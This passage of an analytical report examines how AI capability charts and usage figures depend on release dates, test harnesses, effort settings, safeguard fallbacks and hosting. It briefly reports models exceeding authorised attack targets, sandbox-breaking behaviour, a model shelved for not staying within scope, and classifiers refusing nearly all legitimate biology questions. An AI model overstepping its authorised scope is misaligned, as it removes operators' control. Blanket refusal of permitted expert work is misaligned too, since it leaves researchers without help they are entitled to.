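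Testing also takes time. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart 15 days after release and Gemini 3 Pro 77 days after release. The best model on the chart at a given date may therefore not be the best model METR eventually shows for that date. Models can also drop out later. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer publicly available (METR, 2026).

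ARC Prize, a non-profit that tests models on puzzles most people find easy, adds commercial conditions. A company's API must bring in more than $10 million a month, on the theory that paying customers push a developer to build models that work outside the test. A test run can cost no more than $10,000, and the provider must agree not to keep the test questions. These conditions could exclude a strong model because its developer is small or because it is very expensive to run. When ARC Prize tests an unreleased model, it can withhold the result for up to 30 days after release.

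Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, has the strictest rule on access. As of April 2026, it scored an unreleased model only if the provider publicly committed to opening it to everyone within two weeks of the score. This excluded any model that Anthropic did not plan to open to everyone.

### Where Mythos Preview appears

METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026, before Anthropic announced it, and added it to the chart on May 8, along with a notice that METR's tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR requires a model to be public, but Anthropic had decided not to make this one generally available, so METR seems to treat an announced model with outside users as public.

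METR's page listed GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon, although it had come out on April 23 and its Pro version led Epoch's index at the time. METR's chart included a model that most people couldn't buy and left out GPT-5.5, which they could, so readers couldn't rely on it to identify the best model on sale.

Epoch AI's index has no row for Mythos Preview in the September 1 data, and Epoch doesn't give a reason. The most likely explanation is a shortage of independent scores. A policy against restricted models is less likely, because Epoch included Mythos Preview in a separate index it built from about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks.

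Anthropic scored the model on its own version of the ECI, which partly uses internal benchmarks. With a trend break at Claude Opus 4.5, scores grew 15.5 points a year before the break and 28.8 after it. Outsiders can't reproduce that result without the internal benchmarks, and the scores aren't on the same scale as Epoch's.

Epoch's published data allow a rough test of how much the omission matters. Suppose Mythos Preview would have scored 162.5, the same as Fable 5. GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5 would then no longer have set records, and if the date were February 24, neither would GPT-5.4 Pro. Refitting the line without them gives the following:

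| Treatment of Mythos Preview | Best score on April 7 | Trend, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in Epoch's data | 158.6 | 14.2 |
| Counted from its announcement, April 7 | 162.5 | 14.3 |
| Counted from internal use, February 24 | 162.5 | 14.6 |

Including the model raises the frontier on April 7 by 3.9 points, more than three months of progress at Epoch's rate, but hardly changes the trend. The assumed score may be wrong, and a higher one would steepen the trend more. Still, including the model matters much less for measuring how fast models are improving than for measuring how good the best model is today.

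### How long models stay inside

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives the dates of several periods of internal use, and other accounts add more recent cases.

| Model | Evidence | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Internal use and safety testing before launch | About six months |
| GPT-5 (2025) | METR had access before launch | At least three weeks |
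| OpenAI's mathematics model (2025) | OpenAI kept it back when it launched GPT-5 | Months |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Internal use from February 24, announcement on April 7 | At least six weeks to a restricted release |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (2026) | OpenAI shelved the planned release in September | Never released |

There doesn't appear to be a systematic estimate of the lag, and these cases are hard to average because they are measured from different starting points. METR's three weeks with GPT-5 cover only outside testing, and OpenAI's staff may have used the model for longer. Delaney and colleagues think that internal periods have probably shortened since GPT-4, but say their exact length is often unknown. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis with later updates, lists Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as models that also appear to have been used internally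 before release, but does not give durations.

AI companies do not always release models in order of capability, as OpenAI's mathematics model and GPT-6.1 Astra show. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Acharya and Delaney) describes the mathematics model as capable of a gold-medal performance at the world's most prestigious mathematics competition. OpenAI held it back while launching GPT-5, so the ECI could record only GPT-5.

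OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay "within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra was released on November 17. A series based on release dates will show no advance between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra from OpenAI's largest line of models, even though OpenAI had an intermediate model by late September. How much of GPT-6.2's improvement was already present in GPT-6.1 is unknown. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on internal deployment, which would be a natural place to record when internal use of a model began.

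Developers can now release restricted and general versions of a model on the same day. On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5.2 to organisations that apply for access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model, with extra safeguards on Fable. For most tasks, the public therefore got the model at the same time as the selected organisations, whereas Fable 5 had come nine weeks after Mythos Preview. In cybersecurity and biology, the gap between public and restricted access has no end date, because Fable's safeguards stay in place.

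Even who has access to a restricted model is getting harder to define. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that business customers who haven't applied for Mythos 5.2 can use it indirectly through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws.

The lag could grow again if companies become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, as Delaney and colleagues expect, since a public release would help competitors too. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question expected laboratories to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release. One researcher thought companies would train a large model, keep it, and sell cheaper models trained to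 imitate it. The large model would never have a release date, and the public series would track only its weaker copies.

The interviewees also gave reasons to expect shorter lags, including commercial pressure, leaks and companies' habit of boasting. Twenty interviews can't establish whether lags will lengthen or shorten, but they show that a constant lag is a strong assumption.

### What the lag does to a growth curve

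Suppose the horizon of the best internal model doubles every D months, and every model comes out L months after internal use begins. On any day, the best public model is then the one that was the best internal model L months earlier, so:

internal horizon ÷ public horizon = 2^(L ÷ D)

If horizons double every four months, a lag of six weeks (1.4 months) gives a ratio of about 1.3.

| Lag | Internal horizon ÷ public horizon |
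|---|---|
| Three weeks | 1.1 |
| Six weeks | 1.3 |
| 15 weeks, from Mythos Preview's internal use to Fable 5 | 1.8 |
| Six months | 2.8 |

The ECI yields a similar estimate. At 14 points a year, it rises 1.6 points in six weeks. Epoch reported that when it launched the index, a gain of about five points corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, so a 1.6-point gain corresponds to a horizon about 1.25 times as long.

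For a single model, a factor of 1.3 is small compared with the measurement error. METR (2026) reports that its confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions, and that other reasonable ways of fitting the curve lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. But those errors may partly cancel across many models, while a lag always places the public frontier below the internal one.

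These ratios also depend on the internal model being the same one that is later released, but developers keep training and adjusting models before release. METR's chart labels its Mythos Preview entry "early", and the version in use on February 24 may have been weaker than the one partners received in April. If so, six weeks overstates how far ahead Anthropic's internal capability was.

A constant lag between internal development and public release shifts the public curve to the right without changing its slope, but a changing lag changes the slope too. If the lag grew from 1.5 months to 4.5 months over a year, the models released that year would cover only nine months of internal progress. Internal horizons would still double every four months, but public ones would appear to double every 5.3 months, and a reader of the public chart could mistake the growing lag for a slowdown in progress.

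A shrinking lag between internal use and release makes public progress look faster than internal progress, and this may already have happened. GPT-4 came out after about six months of internal use, and 37 months later Anthropic announced Mythos Preview after six weeks of internal use. If those two cases were typical, the lag shrank by about 4.6 months, so 37 months of releases contained almost 42 months of internal progress. A public doubling time of 4.0 months would then correspond to an internal one of 4.5 months. Two models from different companies are thin evidence, but they are a reason not to attribute every acceleration in the public series to faster research.

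### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch has estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months. The estimate compares only released models, so it doesn't include the time that either kind was used internally before release.

Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, provides a rough check. It came out on July 16, 2026 with an ECI score of 157.3. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first closed model to reach that score, on March 5, so the lag is 4.4 months. The lag is 5.1 months if measured from around February 10, when Epoch's trend line passed 157.3. The result depends on the method because the actual frontier rises in steps.

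Adding six weeks of internal use to a four-month lag gives about 5.4 months between a closed developer first using a capability and an open-weight model matching it. With METR's time horizons doubling every four months, the gap grows from a factor of 2 to about 2.5. This compares a public open-weight model with a private closed one. Moonshot's staff presumably also use models before release, so the two companies' best internal models could still be four months apart, or closer.

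Restricted releases also affect the measured lag. Suppose an open-weight model eventually matches Fable 5's score. If Epoch compares it with public closed models, it would measure the lag from June 9. If Mythos Preview had the same score and Epoch counted it, Epoch would measure the lag from April 7, making it nine weeks longer.

The right starting point depends on the purpose. A company deciding whether to switch from a closed model to an open one can only buy released models, so the four-month figure suits it. A government needs the longer figure if it wants to know how much time it has between a dangerous capability first appearing and anyone being able to download it. Both figures could be too short, because Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise more aggressively for benchmarks, which would make their models look closer to the frontier than they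 are.

### Forecasts with different finishing lines

The forecasting site Metaculus asks when a general AI system will be "publicly announced". AI Futures, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts what the leading developer will have internally, such as a system that can replace its programmers. A forecast about Mythos Preview would have had a different answer under each rule:

| Event that settles the forecast | Date in 2026 |
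|---|---|
| The developer has the model internally | February 24 |
| The developer announces it | April 7 |
| Anyone can use a model of its class | June 9 |

Two forecasters can therefore give different dates without disagreeing about the technology. If one expects a developer to have a certain system in January 2029 and the other expects the developer to announce it in March 2029, a lag like Mythos Preview's explains most of the difference. But forecasters' dates are often several years apart, and then the lag explains very little. In those cases, the forecasters usually also define the system differently.

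"Publicly announced" is a looser condition than "available to the public", because a developer can announce a model long before releasing it. OpenAI publicly acknowledged GPT-6.1 Astra when it said it was holding the model back, and its mathematics model was public knowledge months before anyone outside the company could use it. The looser condition can leave room for argument if the question also requires the system to pass a test, because outsiders may have no access and would have to accept the developer's result.

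Forecasters who extrapolate a public series to an internal milestone need to allow for the lag before public release. Suppose the best internal model had a time horizon of 16 hours on February 24, 2026, and that horizons double every four months. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 3.4 doublings away, so an internal model would reach it in about April 2027. The public would see such a model in May if the lag stayed at six weeks, and in October if it grew to six months.

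A company can reach a milestone internally without anyone outside knowing, so AI Futures' forecast could be right years before there is enough evidence to score it. Metaculus's rule avoids this problem, but it measures developers' willingness to announce progress as well as the progress itself.

### Should only released models count?

The best argument for counting only released models is that outsiders can test them. A developer that reports scores for an internal model chooses the benchmarks, the settings and when to publish, and it can leave out models that do poorly. Epoch tries to limit cherry-picking by running its own evaluations and collecting independent ones, whatever the result, but it couldn't do that for a model that nobody outside the company can use. Release dates are also easier to verify, because the date when internal use began comes from the developer, which may have had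 several versions in use at once.

Even a released model may not get a fair test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to a weaker model. Anthropic also temporarily withdrew its newest models. A chart of the best model so far does not fall when a company withdraws a model, so for a while the frontier may have been a model that nobody could use.

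The case against counting only released models is that risks also arise from models used inside companies. Delaney and colleagues point out that internal models are often the most capable, and have fewer safeguards and wider access than the versions customers use. If a leading company stopped releasing its best models, a release-based chart could go flat just when governments most needed to know what the company had. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* treats unreleased models as a separate category because outsiders who can't assess a model's capabilities can't judge how much damage a thief could do with it.

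Outsiders can test unreleased models when developers let them. METR did so at four companies in early 2026, and Help Net Security reports that METR, Frontier Design and the UK's AI Security Institute tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release. So counting private models towards the frontier doesn't always mean going without independent scores.

Counting models from their release is still the better default for a public chart while lags last only weeks, because a six-week lag understates the frontier by a factor of 1.3, and independent testing protects against errors that could be much larger. This default works badly for models that are never released. METR publishes a horizon once a model is public, and ARC Prize's 30-day deadline for an unreleased model starts on the day of its release, so neither rule sets a date for publishing the result of a model like GPT-6.1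 Astra, even if someone has already tested it.

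## One model, different scores in different channels

A test measures a model together with its set-up, although a chart of the frontier gives each model a single score. The set-up includes instructions the user may never see, a harness that supplies context and tools and runs the model's actions, a setting for how long the model reasons, safeguard classifiers that may block the request, and the servers of whichever company hosts the weights. A chat app, the developer's API and a cloud platform can differ in all of these while offering a model under the same name.

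Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* distinguishes a model, which is what its creator trained, from an endpoint, which is one hosted copy that customers reach through an API. A model may have many endpoints. Every test runs on a particular endpoint with particular settings, but headlines usually mention only the model.

Even the wording of a test prompt can affect scores on one company's models and not on another's. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns that several Claude models may refuse a prompt that tells them to write out their reasoning in a scratchpad before answering. Test prompts have often included similar instructions. A tester who kept such a prompt could record refusals as wrong answers on questions that Claude would have answered without that instruction.

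### Harness and effort

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small, unfamiliar games that come without instructions. The score compares the number of actions a player needs with the number that people needed, so a score of 62.7% doesn't mean a model solved 62.7% of the games. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, although people can solve every game.

ARC Prize published results for two harnesses on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the Provider Adapter harness, OpenAI's system also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary.

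| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%, and the higher-scoring run cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Across effort settings, scores varied by 45 points in the Standard harness and by about three in the Provider Adapter.

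OpenAI had already looked into the cause in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so Sol lost its early observations in long games. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and its output tokens fell to about a sixth.

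OpenAI had an obvious interest in finding that the harness was at fault, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later showed an even larger effect.

OpenAI argues that testers should use these settings because ChatGPT and Codex use them, which is a fair description of those two channels. But OpenAI still offers an older API, which it advises developers to leave, and a developer whose software discards the reasoning between requests works under conditions closer to the Standard harness. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it tests every company's model through the same minimal interface. Equal conditions can still favour some models, since a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more when the harness deletes that reasoning.

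Mixing the two harnesses exaggerates progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra's score is 13 times as high in that comparison, but eight times as high when both models use the Standard harness. If the two settings had also roughly tripled Sol's score on the games used for the official results, Sol would have reached about 22%, and Astra's score would be between four and five times as high. Astra is far ahead in every comparison, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the harness.

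The effort setting alone can also change a ranking. On a test of office work, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives Opus 5 a rating of 1720 at maximum effort, 1693 at extra high and 1606 at high, and gives Claude Fable 5 a rating of 1574. The 114-point gap between Opus 5 at maximum and high effort is more than three times the 32-point gap between Opus 5 at high effort and Fable 5. A customer whose software runs Opus 5 below maximum effort, to save money or time, isn't getting the performance shown at the top of that table.

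### Safeguards on and off

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with different safeguards, as are the 5.2 versions that followed. A classifier checks requests to Fable, and Fable may not answer the ones it flags. What happens to a flagged request depends on the channel.

| Where the user sends a flagged request | What comes back |
|---|---|
| Claude's own app, by default | An answer from a less capable Claude model, with a notice |
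| Anthropic's API, by default | A refusal |
| Anthropic's API, with fallback turned on | Usually an answer from another Claude model, which the response names |
| Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud | A refusal, unless the customer's software retries on another model |

In the app, Anthropic lists Opus 5 as the substitute for biology and chemistry requests and Opus 4.8 for requests about offensive hacking techniques. The classifier also checks files, web search results and anything else the model reads, so a user can trigger the switch without typing anything suspicious. For Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the app then stays on the weaker model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. A benchmark made of separate questions can't measure that effect, because each question starts a new conversation.

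Artificial Analysis lists Claude Opus 5.5 "with fallback", which means that when safeguards stop the named model, another Claude model answers and that answer counts towards the score. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before launch, the substitute, Opus 4.8, took over on about 8% of the tasks in the firm's Intelligence Index, mostly science questions. The label does not include the fallback rate, which varies by model. Opus 5, for example, does not use a fallback for biology and chemistry questions, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

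On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Fable 5 scored 53% with fallback to Opus 4.8, which answered 9% of the questions. Counting those as failures would put Fable 5 between 44% and 53%, or at about 49% if Opus 4.8 got them right about as often as it did on the whole exam. Fable 5 would probably still have beaten Opus 4.8, which scored a little under 46% on its own, but by about half the published margin.

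Some results change far more. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 both with fallback and with refusals counted as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures lowered its score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th. Opus 4.8 had therefore supplied about two fifths of the correct answers credited to Fable 5. On the overall Vals Index, the same change lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so a broad average can hide a near-total block in one subject.

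Users' experience varies just as widely. Anthropic expected fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, while Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. The classifiers might keep a virologist from using Fable 5 almost entirely, though a novelist would rarely notice them.

Safety testers often want a version of a model that ordinary customers can't use. According to TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The results describe what the model does without those classifiers, as it would for an attacker who got past them, rather than what a ChatGPT subscriber can make it do.

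Anthropic tested a "helpful-only" version and the fully trained version of Opus 5 on running covert influence campaigns. The helpful-only version fell well short of being able to run such a campaign on its own, and the fully trained model refused the tasks. A refusal shows how the released model behaves but doesn't show whether it has the ability, so only the helpful-only result supports a claim that Opus 5 can't run these campaigns on its own.

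OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether models go beyond the target they have permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and Astra did so 0% of the time. OpenAI uses the quoted phrase only for Sol. If Astra ran with its safeguards on, some of the improvement could come from the safeguards rather than the model.

### The same weights at different hosts

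Anyone can host an open-weight model, and Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) showed in *Model Equality Testing* that a host's answers often differ from those of the official weights. Their method sends the same prompts to a commercial host and to a copy of the official weights, and compares the answers. If answers from the same source resemble each other more than answers from different sources do, the host is probably serving something different. With about ten answers per prompt, the test typically caught an altered model 77% of the time. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would flag one or two.

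The test detects any difference in the answers, so a flagged endpoint isn't necessarily worse. Measuring quality requires questions with known answers. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes how Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b by running a mathematics competition 32 times at each host, with reasoning effort set to high. Six hosts had a median score of 93.3% (28 of 30 questions). Microsoft Azure scored 80.0%, and CompactifAI, which sells heavily compressed versions of open models, scored 36.7%.

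A Microsoft engineer explained that Azure was running an old version of the software that serves the model, and it ignored the effort setting. Customers who asked for high effort got medium. Microsoft fixed this within days, and Azure's score rose to 93.3%. Before the fix, customers could have paid for months without knowing, since the answers looked normal and the model's name was correct.

Artificial Analysis turned this kind of check into a regular measurement in August 2026. Its Endpoint Accuracy Index compares each host with a copy of the official weights that the firm runs itself, using the settings that the developer recommends. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* describes three tests with equal weight:

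| Test | Size | Repeats | What can go wrong at a host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software tools | 500 tasks | 3 | The host misreads or misformats the tool call |
| Hard academic questions | 250 questions | 10 | A cap on output cuts the model off while it is still reasoning |
| Questions on long documents | 25 questions | 10 | The host cuts the input short |

Hosts also quantize models, storing the weights with less numerical precision to save memory and time, which can lower accuracy. The firm counts a host as matching the reference when the 95% confidence interval around its score includes 100%. The interval allows for random variation in both sets of runs.

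Artificial Analysis (2026) reported large differences for two of the first three models. The worst hosts of GLM-5.2 scored half the reference score or less on the academic questions, because their output limits stopped the model before it finished. Some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on tool calling, compared with 37% for the reference. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference.

The combined index can understate a serious fault. A host that scores 22% on tool calling when the reference scores 37% reaches 59% of the reference on that test. If it matches the reference on the other two tests, its index is 86%, which might look acceptable even to a company whose agents depend entirely on tool calls. But the firm chose the harder questions from each test because they separate hosts well, so a customer with simple requests would probably notice less difference than the index suggests.

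By November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* covered 15 hosts of gpt-oss-120b. Ten scored at least 97% of the reference, and the lowest scored 78%. Comparing some of these scores with those from 2025 shows how quickly a host's ranking can change, though only the rankings are comparable because the tests differed.

| Host | Mathematics score, August 15, 2025 | Mathematics score, August 20, 2025 | Percentage of reference, November 2026 |
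|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | 83.3% | 80.0% | 104% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% | 97% |
| Cerebras | 93.3% | 93.3% | 92% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% | 90% |
| Together AI | 93.3% | 93.3% | 81% |
| Google Vertex | | 83.3% | 78% |

Amazon rose from last of these six to first, while Together AI fell from joint first to fifth. Amazon's 104% probably reflects random variation or slightly favourable settings, since hosting can't make the weights more capable. Price did not predict accuracy. CoreWeave, the cheapest host at about seven cents a task, scored 100%, while Google Vertex charged three times as much and scored 78%.

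Outsiders can't run this kind of check on closed models. Only Anthropic and its cloud partners have Claude's weights. An outside tester could compare Claude on Amazon's cloud with Claude on Anthropic's API, but without the weights couldn't tell whether either matched the model as Anthropic trained it.

### Variants that the public never got

Sometimes the tested model differs from the one people can use. When Meta released its open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on Arena's leaderboard, which put Maverick second. The score came from an "experimental chat version" tuned for conversation. The version people could download ranked 32nd when Arena tested it.

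Meta mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but most readers would have assumed the score belonged to the model they could download. Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the comparisons behind the score and adding the released version to the leaderboard. It said Meta should have made it clearer that the model had been customised to appeal to voters. Arena also changed its policy to stress reproducible results.

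*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Arena before the Llama 4 release, and that developers could choose which results to make public. Choosing the best of many results raises the score even if the variants are equally good. If 27 identical models each got a rating with a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would on average be about 20 points above the true one. If the variants differ in quality, choosing among them is ordinary product development, but the winner's score is still likely to be a little too high.

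Arena's operators disputed parts of the paper and reasonably argued that new votes after release gradually correct a score that started high by luck. That correction works only if the public gets the variant that earned the score. Arena's later two-week rule on public access deals with the Llama 4 case, but it doesn't by itself stop a developer from testing many variants and releasing only the one that scored highest.

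### What a model can do, and what a user gets

A score can show the best a model can do or what someone gets through a particular channel, and these need different test set-ups.

| | Best case | As served |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The one that gets the most from the model | The one in the product |
| Effort | The setting with the highest score | The default, or the one the user pays for |
| Safeguards | Off | On, with refusals and substitutes handled as in that channel |
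| Hosting | Official weights at the recommended precision | The user's own provider |

A government that wants to know whether a model could help someone attack a power grid needs to know the most the model can do. A low score with classifiers on might only show that the classifiers work, and they may not stop a determined attacker. A hospital choosing software needs the score for the model as customers receive it, which can vary even within one company's API. For example, Vals AI reported scores for Fable 5 on graduate-level science questions of 93% with fallback turned on and 56% without it, and each was right for customers using that setting.

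Availability also matters to the hospital. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Fable 5 with fallback first on its index, with 60 points, although Anthropic had withdrawn the model. The highest-scoring model anyone could buy was Opus 4.8, with 56.

ARC Prize's Standard harness holds conditions equal across companies, which makes it useful for ranking models. It doesn't measure exactly what a model can do or what its users get, and it may understate both. Even the Provider Adapter's scores aren't an upper limit in general. In a third harness, Astra could run its own code, and wrote maze solvers and planning programs for the games. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no such tools.

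As-served scores go out of date, because a developer can retune its classifiers and a host can change its software without renaming anything. Azure's result for gpt-oss-120b was out of date within a week. Best-case scores are only lower bounds on what a model can do. By the end of July 2026, changing two settings had roughly tripled Sol's score on the public games. Its 7.8% early that month had looked like evidence that the model could hardly learn an unfamiliar game.

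## Reporting choices that would make the figures auditable

A figure is auditable if a second party with the same records and the same written rules would reach the same number. The records don't have to be public. An accounting firm, for example, can check a company's revenue without publishing its invoices. An auditable figure can still mislead if its rules are strange, but readers can see what is strange about them.

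Most published usage figures come without the rules for what was counted. Google presumably has complete logs behind the 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month that it announced in May 2026. Two engineers with those logs could still produce different totals, because Google hasn't said whether its figure includes cached input, tokens used by its own staff, or the Claude tokens it resells.

Written rules reduce disagreement between raters but don't eliminate it. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, two researchers separately scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each with a written definition, and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores. They settled the other 138 by discussion. Sorting conversations into tasks takes similar judgement, so an auditor could expect only an approximate match to a published share of conversations about programming. A token count should match almost exactly,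 because software already produces it for billing.

### Ten lines for a usage report

| Line | What the company states | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The channels, products and places included, and a list of exclusions | Taking a part for the whole, as happened with OpenAI's API rate in October 2025 |
| Volume by channel | Separate amounts for apps, first-party API, cloud resale, private contracts and restricted releases | Combining task shares with the wrong weights |
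| Internal use | Its own line, outside the customer total | Reading the work of the company's own agents as demand |
| Resold calls | Which company counts a call made through a reseller | Counting one call twice in an industry total |
| Unit | New input, cached input, reasoning and visible output, separately | Reading longer reasoning or repeated input as more use |
| People | Accounts or people, and over what period | Counting one person twice |
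| Dates | The first and last day covered | Comparing one company's March with another's June |
| Scores | Exact model version, host, harness, effort and safeguards | Crediting the model with a gain from its set-up |
| Coverage | An estimate of the share of all use inside the boundary | Treating a large sample as a complete one |
| Restatement | Past figures recalculated when the boundary changes | Reading a new definition as growth |

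The unit matters most for agents. In the earlier example of an agent that makes ten calls, the model reads 29,000 tokens for the first time, rereads 216,000 from the cache and writes 10,000. A company that counts everything reports 255,000 tokens, and one that leaves out cached input reports 39,000. If both published the three amounts separately, a reader could calculate both totals for each company.

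Companies would also have to say which models' tokens they count. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* points out that a single request may pass through safety classifiers, a routing model and output filters as well as the model the customer asked for. Counting the tokens of a classifier that reads the whole exchange would roughly double the total.

The simplest rule for resold calls is for the model's developer to count them under cloud resale and for the cloud company to report them on a separate line for other developers' models. Suppose a developer handles 100 units of use directly and 40 through a cloud company, which also handles 200 units of use of its own models. Adding the two companies' totals gives 380 units, but customers used only 340, because both companies count the 40 resold units. Anyone calculating an industry total can avoid this error by leaving out the cloud company's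 separate line.

This rule works only if the reseller tells the developer how many tokens it handled. Otherwise the developer should leave the cell empty and name the company that holds the data. Under the Transparency Index, a company can already generally earn the point by stating that it lacks the information and naming the party it depends on.

Counting users exactly would require a company to link each person's work account to their personal one, which many users would reasonably dislike. The company could instead publish the number of accounts of each kind and let readers work out a range. For example, if it has 100 million personal accounts and 30 million work accounts, and nobody has two of the same kind, it has between 100 million and 130 million users.

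Developers that publish open weights will always have to guess part of their coverage, because nobody records all use of downloaded copies. They could still report coverage for the use they can measure and list the downloaded copies as unmeasured.

When a company changes its boundary, it should publish at least one period on both the old and the new basis. Otherwise, readers can't tell how much of a change in the figures comes from the new method, as happened with the Transparency Index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by the university research centre involved in the project, reports that the average score fell by 17 points from 2024. But the team had kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, made several stricter, and scored a different set of companies. Seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse, so the change of companies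 can't explain the whole drop, but the stricter indicators might. Scoring those nine companies on both sets of indicators would have separated the two effects, though it would have taken much more work.

### Anthropic's first half of 2026

Anthropic's stock-market filing makes the first half of 2026 a good period for testing these lines. In the table below, "filed" figures come from the registration statement, although Anthropic's 2026 accounts are unaudited. "Estimated" figures were calculated from filed ones, and "company-stated" figures are those Anthropic published elsewhere.

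| Use | Revenue | Tokens | Compute cost | Share of the ten most common tasks, February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own apps | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; free access at most $0.64 billion (estimated) | 19% (company-stated) |
| First-party API | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 33% (company-stated) |
| Cloud resale | $7.8 billion (estimated) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Private contracts | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
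| Restricted release (Mythos Preview) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| All paying customers | $16.29 billion (filed) | Unknown | $2.38 billion (filed) | Unknown |
| Internal use | None | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Whole company | $16.29 billion (filed) | Unknown | $8.95 billion, including training (filed) | Unknown |

The filing gives the dates. According to the filing, Anthropic counts the full price the customer pays for resold calls. The Economic Index covers at most an estimated 52% of customer spending. Anthropic's method for counting cached tokens and people with two accounts is unknown.

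The token column is empty, so a reader can't tell whether Anthropic's customers used more or fewer tokens than Google's API customers. At an average price of $10 per million tokens, $16.29 billion would have bought about 270 trillion tokens a month, and at $2 per million, about 1,360 trillion. Both prices are hypothetical, and subscribers don't pay by the token, but the two estimates fall well below and well above the 691 trillion tokens a month that Google's APIs were handling in the spring.

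Without volumes by channel, outsiders can't combine the app and API task shares into one figure for Claude, or tell whether customers who buy through a cloud provider pay more per token than those who buy directly. They also can't conclude that use grew as fast as revenue, because customers may have moved to more expensive models.

The empty cell for internal use may matter most. The filing combines internal use with training and research, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic's own agents used more computing power than all its paying customers or only a small fraction as much. Anthropic probably has the number, because it valued its internal use at list prices for the filing, which would have required token counts for each model.

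### How accountants and emissions reporters handle the same problem

Listed companies often publish unofficial measures of profit that leave out costs they consider unusual. Since 2003, US rules have required them to also show the closest official measure and reconcile the two, usually in a table that lists each item added or removed. A company can still promote the more flattering number, but readers can see what it left out.

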